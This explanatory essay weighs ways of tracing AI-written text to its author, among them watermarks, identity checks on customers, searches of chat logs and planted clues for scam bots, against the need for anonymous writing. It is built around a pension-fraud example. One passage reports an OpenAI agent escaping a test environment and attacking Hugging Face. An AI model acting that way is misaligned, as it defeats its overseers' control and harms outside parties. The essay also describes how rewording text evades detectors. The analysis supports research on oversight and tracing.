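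In principle, readers could learn to distrust unsigned letters, but this works only once nearly every honest author signs. Imagine 1,000 letters about lost pensions, of which 990 are from genuine pension funds and ten are fraudulent. If the funds sign a tenth of their letters, 901 letters are unsigned and only about 1% of those are frauds. If the funds sign 99% of their letters, about 20 are unsigned and half of those are frauds. A missing signature is then a serious warning, but treating it as one is unfair to a small charity that never obtained a certificate.

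A valid signature also does not prove good intentions. A fraudster could register a company with a reassuring name and sign every letter as the standard requires.

### Why OpenAI held back until 2026

OpenAI had a text watermark well before the EU required one. The Decoder (2024), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button." A global survey for the company found four-to-one support for AI detection. But OpenAI's internal research found nearly a third of ChatGPT users would be put off by a text detector. According to The Decoder, this commercial risk probably explained the delay.

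In public, OpenAI gave other reasons, saying that bad actors could easily get round the mark and that marking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI*. It also worried about false positives. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written texts.

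Leaving the account number out doesn't remove the stigma. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, whereas light proofreading may leave too little to detect. Someone who drafts a job application in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will submit a marked text, while a native speaker who asks only for corrections probably won't. The detector would be right in both cases, but an employer who took the mark as a sign that the applicant hadn't done the work would be wrong, because the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

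This differs from the better-known bias in AI detectors that judge style, which have flagged non-native writers unusually often because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector looks for a key instead, so Nemecek and colleagues caution against assuming that it has the same bias.

OpenAI changed course on 5 October 2026, when it announced a text watermark in response to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company did not claim to have solved the problems it had raised in 2024.

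OpenAI calls its method textGrain. Like SynthID-Text, it hides a statistical signal in the model's word choices, and OpenAI says it performed at least as well as SynthID-Text in internal comparisons. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company published no figures for those comparisons. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders test the method but not how the company assigns its keys.

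OpenAI's rollout is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who build on its models can switch the mark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. According to Rijo, it reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal any prompts. A fraudster who used ChatGPT outside the EU to write the pension letter would by default get text with no watermark.

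## The case for verifying the customer and leaving the text alone

OpenAI has an account for whoever requested the pension letter, a payment record if that person paid, and probably a copy of the chat, even if the letter has no watermark. Supporters of customer checks want providers to build on these records and leave the wording alone. A provider would find out who its customers are, log what it sends them, watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic writes in *Identity verification on Claude* that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it."

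This approach lets the provider judge the request as well as the text. The finished letter might look like one from a genuine pension fund, but a prompt that asks how to make pensioners pay for money that doesn't exist reveals the fraud. The provider can also act before anyone sends the letter, whereas a watermark helps only after somebody finds the text and becomes suspicious.

Under this approach, the provider has to scan its customers' chats and collect identity documents, which thieves could steal and courts could demand. A careful fraudster may also evade the scan by wording the prompt innocently.

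### From banks to rented computers

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they help authorities trace the proceeds of crime. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed them for companies that rent out chips for training AI models. US export controls had kept Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips since October 2022, but they could still rent them over the internet.

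A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it could estimate how much computing a customer had used without looking at the customer's data or code. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at about the amount used to train models like GPT-4. Before a customer crossed it, the company would identify the customer's directors and owners, check their details against government registries and report high-risk cases to the government.

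Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the proposal would have affected only a handful of developers at the time. It would not cover the pension fraudster, who only needs to use a finished model for a few seconds.

The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024 that would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department wanted to stop foreign attackers from using rented computers against US infrastructure, including by training large AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders, from January 2021 and October 2023.

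The department apparently never finalized the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In May 2025, the department announced that it would withdraw a separate export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that after the withdrawal, no US export control would restrict renting cloud computing.

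### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that run chatbots have gone further than the government. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring identity documents from developers who wanted to use some of its models through its programming interface. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations would not qualify. Customers' posts in the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* show that they soon had to pass the check to use o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models.

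Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests several motives for the requirement, including keeping out developers from hostile countries and protecting the models from theft. Forrester also expects OpenAI to want to match real identities to prompts and responses that slip past its safeguards. Forrester is guessing at OpenAI's reasons, but such matching would be identity binding without a watermark.

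The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, are stricter in that each person may now verify only one account or organisation, but customers who fail the check keep whatever access they already had. Outside this scheme, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company "occasionally" needs a government document from users.

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. Users may have to pass one to use certain capabilities, or as part of what Anthropic calls "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety or compliance measures. That June, an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the new privacy policy's identity requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that the check would let them appeal instead of losing the account, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy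 policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page allows much wider use than that, and the company has since extended the checks to businesses.

| | Egan and Heim's proposal | US cloud rule (proposed) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | Companies that rent enough computing to train a leading model | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Mainly developers and businesses | Selected users and organisations |
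| What triggers it | Approaching a computing threshold | Becoming a customer | Asking for certain models, features or programmes | Certain capabilities, integrity checks or a flagged account |
| What is collected | Company papers, plus owners' names, birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers | Identifying information | Physical government ID, sometimes a selfie, and business records | Physical government ID, sometimes a selfie or face template, and business records |
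| Who holds it | The cloud company | The cloud company or reseller | OpenAI or its contractor | Persona, an identity-checking company |
| What it unlocks | Computing above the threshold | Rented computing | The model, feature or programme | The capability, or an appeal for a flagged account |

Anthropic can look up verification records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. An investigator with a legal order might therefore get the chat from Anthropic and the passport photo from Persona.

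Customers have complained about the checks. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, predicted that the biometric data would end up with whoever bought or hacked a failed contractor. Another customer wrote in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that Persona had accepted a valid document but OpenAI had refused access anyway, without giving a reason or allowing another try. OpenAI still tells customers that nobody can manually override a result.

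Neither company requires an identity document from everyone who signs up. A fraudster who wants a 400-token letter does not need the newest model or a restricted feature, so they may never face a check.

### Finding a pasted letter in the log

If the fraudster pasted the pension letter unchanged, the provider could search its output log for a long run of words from it, the way a search engine finds a phrase in quotation marks.

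An exact match of that length is very strong evidence. If the model had two equally likely words to choose from at one token in five, the 400-token letter could have come out in 2⁸⁰ ways, or about a million billion billion, so two customers would almost never receive the same one by chance. However, if a developer used a setting that removes the randomness, two customers who sent the same prompt could get the same answer.

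But a match proves only that an account received the text. *Ideal Attribution* warns that a user can plant almost any text in a log by telling the model to copy it. This could also happen innocently if a pensioner who is suspicious of the letter pastes it into ChatGPT and asks for a corrected or simplified copy. A search would then find both the pensioner's account and the fraudster's, and the investigator would have to compare the dates and read the prompts to tell them apart.

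The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests opening such searches to the public. After the companies removed personal details, search engines could index what free chatbots write and show readers any exact match. Someone on the pensioners' forum could then find the letter labelled as a ChatGPT record, with no name attached. According to the memo, people might still work out who a user was from the outputs. Letting users opt out would protect them, but the fraudster would opt out too.

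### When the letter has changed

Exact matching gets harder once the fraudster rewords every sentence. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching the log for similar text instead:

1. The provider stores every response its model writes.
2. Given a suspect text, software scores its similarity to each stored response.
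3. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the software reports that the model wrote the text.

They tried two measures of similarity. One compares meanings, and the other, a standard search method called BM25, counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

To test the idea, Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and used it to rewrite answers of about 300 tokens. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. The figures below are for answers by GPT2-XL, a small early model, under DIPPER's heaviest rewriting.

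| Method | Caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| An early watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's 2023 text classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Log search by meaning, 3,000 stored answers | 100% | 87.7% |
| Log search by BM25, 3,000 stored answers | 100% | 97.8% |
| Log search by meaning, 9,000 stored answers | 100% | 75.4% |
| Log search by BM25, 9,000 stored answers | 100% | 95.2% |

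The larger set was harder to search because it contained three models' answers to the same questions. A real log would also contain many near-duplicates, including letters that genuine pension funds had drafted with the same chatbot. Near-duplicates cause the most trouble when the search compares meanings, because two letters about forgotten pensions mean much the same thing.

BM25 also worked fairly well with a larger database. As the number of stored texts rose from one million to 15 million, its detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for texts based on old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for texts based on Wikipedia. Text length mattered more than database size. BM25 caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token paraphrases, but its results levelled off from about 50 tokens, so the pension letter would be long enough.

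Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's responses would fill only five terabytes a month, which would fit on a portable hard disk, and that a laptop could search them in 130 seconds. They based their estimates on two billion visits a month, but their largest test used 15 million texts, less than 1% of that number.

These results show how well searching a log can detect that a model wrote a text, but identifying the customer is harder. In the study, a high score against any stored response counted as a success, whereas an investigator who wants to name the customer needs the right response to score highest. At a 1% false-positive rate, searching the log for 1,000 letters that people wrote themselves would also match about ten of them to unrelated customers' chats.

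Limiting the search to the period when someone probably generated the text, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, reduces that risk. For the pension letter, this limit would exclude every chat after the forum post, including the suspicious pensioner's.

Later work accepts the method and examines its drawbacks. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), says that log search could be the most accurate detection method wherever the law allows it, and that it might serve as evidence in court. *Ideal Attribution* gives several reasons for providers not to keep a complete log. A company that stores every chat is liable if they leak and has to comply with data-protection law. Some business customers also pay for a service that keeps nothing, so the provider has no records to trace them with.

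### Planting a clue for the log

A newer method searches the log for text sent to the model instead of text it generated. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (*Who Owns This Agent?*, 2026) designed it for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, such as chatting with victims of a romance scam.

Suppose such a bot is writing to a pensioner, and the police take over the pensioner's side of the conversation:

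1. They slip a unique reference code into a message and note the time.
2. The bot sends the message to its model so that it can reply.
3. The police give the code and the time to the companies that might be running the model.
4. Each company searches only the chats active at that moment and looks up the account behind any match.

The scammer could defeat this by using software to reword each message before the model sees it. For that case, Chocron and colleagues plant a combination of traits, such as a topic, a mood and a manner of speaking. A scam bot has to respond to these to keep its victim talking, so removing them would spoil the scam. Many people share any one trait, but five traits chosen from 30 give 142,506 combinations, and the search covers only a short period.

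In tests by Chocron and colleagues, which included 200,000 artificial conversations, unique codes led to the right session almost every time when nobody tried to evade them. The researchers also report that the traits survived deliberate rewriting. Companies would have to agree to run these searches and respond only to authorised requests.

This method solves the problem of short messages, because the investigator chooses what to look for. It wouldn't help with the pension letter, which the fraudster posted once, unless somebody replied and a bot answered. It also can't trace an agent whose model runs on the scammer's own computers.

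Chocron and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an incident from 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its test. Neither company knew the attack and the odd behaviour were connected until their investigations converged.

### How OpenAI catches people now

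OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). It was not watermarking text at the time, so its investigators relied on account data, chats and outside help.

Someone other than the AI provider often noticed the misuse first. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) traces the investigation of a Cambodian scam network to a lead from WhatsApp. In a phishing case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Russian-speaking users who were developing malware gave themselves away by posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups, according to OpenAI (2025).

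Chats can reveal more about a user than a passport would. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. The people behind it asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, and those reports revealed their security precautions.

One case comes close to tracing a text found elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. The users generated batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. Some of the social media accounts in the wider network had no visible connection to Rybar. OpenAI made the connection using its own records, even though the comments were probably too short for a watermark to carry an account number.

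These reports rarely trace the activity to a verified person. OpenAI attributes it to groups of accounts, to networks or, in the malware case, to a single Russian-speaking "operator" with several accounts. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports bans on accounts "linked to Chinese law enforcement", romance scammers and influence operations. The people behind several accounts had committed cybercrimes while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

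OpenAI usually responds by banning the accounts and sharing information with other companies. In the Cambodian case it also passed information to the authorities. OpenAI can ban an account without knowing the user's name, which may be why its reports seldom give one. The reports also cover only the misuse that OpenAI caught and chose to publish, so they can't show how much it missed.

Some of the users OpenAI banned came back. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work. When they do, each provider sees only part of the operation and can close only its own accounts.

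### When the account holder is not the culprit

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. If a fraudster has broken into the account, the log leads to its owner, who is another victim. A more thorough identity check makes this mistake look more convincing.

A fraudster might also pay somebody to open an account in their own name and hand it over, so the document and selfie would be real. Police could at least question the account holder, who might know the fraudster only by an online nickname and have earned very little.

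A fraudster might also open the account with stolen or forged documents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reject scans and photocopies and may ask for a selfie, so a leaked picture of a passport should not be enough. But some of the people they are trying to keep out specialise in this kind of deception. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes bans on accounts used to help people get IT jobs deceptively.

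The timing of the check therefore matters, because a check at sign-up does not stop an account from changing hands the next day. Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts come later, and a fraudster with a rented account would have to get the original holder to show a face and a document again. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* warned that users who had passed the check might still be banned for repeated misuse or for opening an account from an unsupported location.

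In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they wanted the exchanges to train their own models to copy Claude's abilities, a practice called distillation. The total works out to only about 670 exchanges per account, and many honest customers probably use Claude as much. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

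Anthropic attributed the activity to companies without knowing who had opened each account. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, reports that Anthropic compared network addresses, account metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and confirmed its findings with industry partners. Such evidence improves as a group opens more accounts, since each one is another chance to make a mistake. It would be much less useful for identifying a person who opened a single account to write a single letter.

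The company responded with stronger account verification, among other measures, according to a Russian-language summary of *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. If every account had required a different person's ID and face, the three developers would have needed 24,000 people. A large company might still find that many, or use fewer accounts more heavily, but the heavier use would be easier to notice.

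### What banks have learned

Banks have dealt with these problems for much longer. In the US they must identify customers and the real owners of companies, check risky clients more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the US in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide.

Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few US banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own rules for identity checks, so in the US they risk no comparable penalty for checking too few people.

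Customers adapted as well. When banks had to report transactions over $10,000 in a day, some people split their money into smaller amounts or across several accounts, and Congress made this a crime. Criminals also hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. When Egan and Heim wrote, the US Treasury was about to require companies to report who controlled them, decades after the first reporting rules.

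Someone misusing AI could split the work in the same way, by asking one chatbot for the letter, a second for replies to victims and a third for the payment page. Each request would look harmless by itself. Banks have some protection against this, because governments have agreed on common standards and 166 national financial intelligence units share information. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to share information about evasive customers too, but warned that US competition law might restrict this.

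These figures show that verification at scale is possible but expensive, that people can evade it, and that companies take it more seriously when regulators punish neglect. None of the figures measures how much crime the checks prevented.

AI providers also have a harder task than banks in one respect. A stolen payment passes through the bank, which can sometimes freeze it. The chatbot's provider sees the pension letter but not how somebody uses it, so it has to recognise the fraud from the conversation or wait for a complaint.

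### What verification adds to a ban

Without identity checks, a banned user can open another account. If the provider requires a document and allows one account per person, a banned user has to find somebody else's document and, if a selfie is also required, a selfie that matches the document. OpenAI originally let one document verify about four organisations a year, but now lets it verify only one.

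How much this hurts a criminal gang depends on how quickly the provider catches its accounts. Suppose the gang sends scam messages and one recipient in 1,000 pays $30, so each message earns three cents on average. Suppose also that a new unverified account costs the gang $1 and a verified one costs $50.

| Messages sent before each ban | Account cost per message, unverified | Account cost per message, verified |
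|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 cents | 10 cents |
| 5,000 | 0.02 cents | 1 cent |

If the provider bans each account after 500 messages, verification turns a profitable scam into a losing one, but the gang still makes money if the ban comes after 5,000. Verification therefore makes good detection more effective but can't replace it.

The obstacle is greater for a lone fraudster, who usually can't pass a face check as someone else or get hold of other people's passports. But today's checks would often miss this person. After a ban, the pension fraudster could register again with a new email address, and would need a document only if they requested a restricted feature or aroused suspicion.

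The fraudster could also go elsewhere. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that the checks will discourage hackers, but that some users will switch to providers that don't ask for documents or run models on their own computers. A ban at one company would apply at others only if the companies shared the identities of the people they had banned. Sharing them would make it much harder for the fraudster to return, but it would also make a mistaken ban much worse for the customer.

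## The case for leaving authors anonymous

AI companies must collect customers' names before they can share the names of those they ban, and defenders of anonymity object to that collection. Any system that can trace the pension letter can also trace whatever else people write with the same chatbot. Suppose a nurse discovers that a hospital is hiding patient deaths. The nurse describes the evidence in Polish, has a chatbot translate the memo into English, and sends it unsigned to a newspaper. The same steps used to identify the fraudster could identify the nurse.

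A provider has to embed account numbers before it knows what customers will do with the text, so it can't mark only the text that will be used for fraud. Defenders of anonymity therefore see the risk to honest writers as part of the design and doubt that the benefits justify it.

### A $100 fine in Ohio

American law protects unsigned writing, and a leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some bore McIntyre's name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required election literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it, and the state's elections commission fined McIntyre $100. McIntyre died during the litigation, but the estate's executor continued the case, and seven of the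 nine justices ruled against Ohio.

The Court said an honest person might not sign because they fear retaliation or social ostracism, value their privacy, or hope readers will judge the argument without prejudging its author. Because the leaflets were political speech, Ohio had to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to serve an overriding state interest.

Ohio argued that the rule informed voters and helped prevent fraud and libel. The Court dismissed the first argument because the name of an unknown private citizen does little to help a reader judge a leaflet. It took the second more seriously and accepted that the rule might help enforcement and deter some liars. But Ohio already had laws against false campaign statements, and the rule also applied to truthful leaflets. The Court added that wrongdoers might use false names and addresses, just as a fraudster could show a chatbot company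 someone else's passport.

This protection has limits. The Court left room for "a more limited identification requirement" and said that states may punish fraud directly, so the pension fraudster could not use the ruling as a defence. Scalia (1995), dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, noted that every state except California had some version of Ohio's rule, which suggests that many legislatures had weighed the same interests differently from the Court.

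A law requiring chatbots to embed account numbers would, like Ohio's rule, cover honest and dishonest writers alike, and it would reach far more than election leaflets. But readers would see no name, so a court might consider the law less intrusive than a compulsory signature. The First Amendment would not stop a company from embedding the numbers voluntarily, because the amendment restrains governments.

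### The United Nations test

International human rights law offers a more general test. Kaye (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, examined encryption and anonymity as the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression. The report separates the right to hold opinions, which includes forming them, from the right to express them. Governments may never interfere with the first. They may restrict the second, including by limiting anonymity, if the restriction meets three conditions:

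1. A precise and public law sets it out, and a court or other independent body supervises its use.
2. It protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
3. It is necessary, which means more than useful or desirable, and it is the least intrusive measure that could work.

An order to identify the author of the pension letter could meet all three requirements, because a judge would examine the evidence against one account. A duty to identify everyone who uses a chatbot would be hard to justify under the third. Kaye argues that the state's burden of justification is very high when a measure affects many people who pose no threat.

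The report therefore recommends that governments not require people to identify themselves to use online services, and that companies reconsider their own policies. Governments have often done the opposite. By 2015, nearly 50 African countries required people to register their details when activating a SIM card or were introducing such a rule. South Korea's Constitutional Court, however, had struck down that country's real-name law for websites.

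Kaye wrote before chatbots became popular, but he counted saved notes and search histories among the ways people hold opinions. If the nurse first asked a chatbot whether the hospital's conduct was illegal, that conversation was closer to forming an opinion than to publishing one. A law that made the provider store it under the nurse's legal name would then arguably interfere with the right to hold opinions, which allows no exceptions.

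### Borrowed words, original ideas

A letter written without AI carries no account number, though its style and content may give clues to who wrote it. But the nurse's translated memo would be marked throughout because the chatbot chooses every word, as with the job application translated from Polish. This would happen even though every fact and argument in the memo came from the nurse.

The risk is therefore greatest for people who need the most help with their writing. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* mentions non-native English speakers and some disabled people among those with good reasons to use AI tools. Whistleblowers might also use a chatbot to disguise a writing style that colleagues could recognise. If the chatbot added account marks to its output, the mark in the disguised text would identify the whistleblower's account.

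Today's watermarks would show only which company's model translated the memo. If the mark also carried an account number, the hospital couldn't read the number, but it could sue over the memo and ask a court to make the provider identify the customer. Without the number, the hospital would have to work out which of its employees knew about the deaths, or persuade a court to order a search of the provider's logs.

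The account could reveal the nurse's conversations with the AI as well as a name. The nurse might have pasted in shift notes or explained who signed which form to get a good translation, or asked how to avoid being fired. The newspaper would protect its source, but the provider might have to hand over a conversation that also exposed colleagues who had helped.

### From a labelling rule to a journalist's name

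In July 2026, the human rights group WITNESS launched a report in Geneva that examines similar dangers in C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, the report uses seven scenarios to show how tools that verify a file's history could disclose identities or aid surveillance. The group supports such tools but wants safeguards built in.

Techdirt quotes one scenario about a documentary filmmaker who uses no AI at all:

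1. The filmmaker installs editing software that foreign distributors require and enters a name, an email address and a country.
2. By default, the software adds these account details to the Content Credentials of every exported file. The option to turn this off is in an advanced menu that the filmmaker has never opened.
3. The filmmaker happens to record managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad.
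4. The filmmaker's name travels inside the file.

A government could also produce this result deliberately. After requiring credentials on published material, it could require that they name the creator, or that journalists register with a national authority to obtain them. C2PA already permits identity assertions, so the standard would not need to change. The group's more immediate worry is that a well-meaning regulator could make credentials compulsory without understanding what other information they can carry.

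C2PA, which develops the standard, lists possible harms in its *Initial Adoption Assessment*, including laws that abuse the system to enforce journalists' identity.

Leaving out the name may not keep an author anonymous. In another scenario, a human rights organisation keeps its name off footage of war crimes, but the credentials still show which editing tool it used. The organisation has also published signed videos made with the same tool, and few other people in the region use it, so the state can work out where the footage came from.

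These scenarios are fictional and concern media files. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) describes privacy concerns about embedded metadata as particularly acute for activists and whistleblowers. The nurse could remove the metadata by pasting the memo into an email, but a mark in the wording would be harder to remove.

The argument that one rule could lead to a further one does apply to text. A government could first require a model-only watermark and later tell providers to give every account its own key, and outsiders couldn't detect the change. The EU has not taken this second step. The scenarios are therefore a good case for legal limits on what information a watermark may carry, but a weaker one against model-only watermarks.

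Some designs would hide the author's identity even from the organisation that vouches for the work. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency and fears a hostile government. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, so that nobody can compel it to do so. An AI provider that ties every text to a verified account can identify the user, and so could be compelled to.

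### Wikipedia after Snowden

Defenders of anonymity also worry that people will censor themselves if they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the scale of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious.

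Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19% after the revelations, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

That comparison can't separate a sudden fright from a gradual decline, so Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013. Leaving out random error, the model is

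*views* = *a* + *b* × *month* + *c* × *after* + *d* × *months since*.

Here *a* is the starting level of views and *b* is the monthly trend before the revelations. The variable *after* switches from 0 to 1 when the revelations appear, so *c* measures the sudden change in views and *d* measures any change in the trend. A chilling effect should make *c* negative. The estimated drop was 995,085 views, about a third of May's total, with no statistically significant change in the long-term trend.

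The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's careful method but notes that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to mobile devices. That shift could account for part of the 19% drop in the average. A gradual shift explains a sudden fall less well, so the result from the trend lines is more persuasive.

The analysis drew harsher criticism when it became evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought over NSA surveillance. *Second Salzberg Declaration* (Salzberg, 2019), a statistician's report for the government, called the model "deeply flawed" and its results misleading, based partly on an examination of the individual articles. With only 48 articles, a burst of news about one subject can distort the total for all of them.

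The study's survey also suggests some caution. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), below the midpoint of 3.

Other studies have had mixed results. Marthews and Tucker, whose design Penney adapted, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5% after the same revelations, according to The Signpost. Preibusch examined Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities, and found that people changed their behaviour at once but that the effect "faded quickly". Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign in an experiment that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. One in six writers surveyed by PEN America, a writers' organisation, had curbed what they wrote,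 according to The Intercept (2016).

The evidence supports a real but uncertain effect on what people look up, and the effect may not last. None of these studies measured how people use a chatbot when they know its text can be traced to them. A provider that releases names only under a court order may also frighten people less than a secret intelligence programme does.

Supporters of binding can't easily dismiss the chilling effect on legitimate authors, because it works the same way as deterrence. If fear of being traced can stop a fraudster from sending a letter, it can also stop a nurse from sending a memo. The nurse probably has less practice at evading detection, and so may be easier to deter.

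### Subpoenas and stolen passports

Records can end up with people the customer never expected to see them. Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Private litigants can also obtain chats, as lawyers for the alleged stalker's ex-girlfriend did.

A lawsuit can even expose customers who are not involved in it. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order affected chats that users had chosen to delete and remained in force until September. In November, the judge told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The publishers were not trying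 to identify anyone, but the case shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete chats.

Privacy Guides' *Real-Name Policies* points out that a site can leak the legal names it stores even if it doesn't display them, and that companies handling identity documents attract attackers. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals from users trying to show that they were old enough to use the service.

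To trace the nurse's memo, a thief would need users' passport photos, the table that links numbers to accounts, and either the watermark key or a detector. A provider that adopted full binding would have to keep all of these available for as long as it wanted to trace texts, and insiders or intruders might get hold of them together.

### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of binding reply that providers already hold account data, so an account mark would expose hardly anyone new. This is largely right if the provider keeps full logs, because an exact search could find the nurse's translation with or without a mark. The reply is weaker once the provider has deleted the chat, because the mark lasts as long as the memo does. It also doesn't justify identity checks, since the provider can disclose much less about a nurse who signed up with a spare email address than about one who showed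 a passport. And if investigators can already identify the author from logs, an account mark helps them little.

Anonymity matters most to a small minority of users. Most have nothing to fear from a sealed record that only a court can open, since nobody will want to trace a recipe or a birthday speech. But if one in 10,000 of 180 million users wrote something that could get them fired or jailed, that would be 18,000 people.

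The protection a seal gives those people is also only as reliable as the courts and the company's security. According to Privacy Guides, Facebook asked a blogger known as La Gringa, who criticised the Honduran government, for a copy of an official ID. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 37 press workers killed in Honduras between 1992 and 2023, and nobody was punished for 90% of the murders. La Gringa would have had little reason to trust a promise that only a court would see the ID.

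Sealing the records is still much better than routine access, and an order for one account fits Kaye's conditions well. But sealing only limits who may open a record, and the objection to identifying everyone is to creating the record at all.

The interests of victims are a harder objection to answer. The pensioners lost money, and the alleged stalker's ex-girlfriend could get the chat logs only because OpenAI still had them. Kaye accepts the rights and reputations of others as a reason to restrict expression, and the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that anonymity can shield fraud. The argument for an absolute right to anonymity fails because such a right would leave these people with no way to find out who had harmed them.

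Victims also need anonymity. Privacy Guides notes that people escaping violent partners or stalkers may depend on an online identity that their abuser doesn't know. An abuser could falsely claim defamation and ask a court to reveal the person behind an account.

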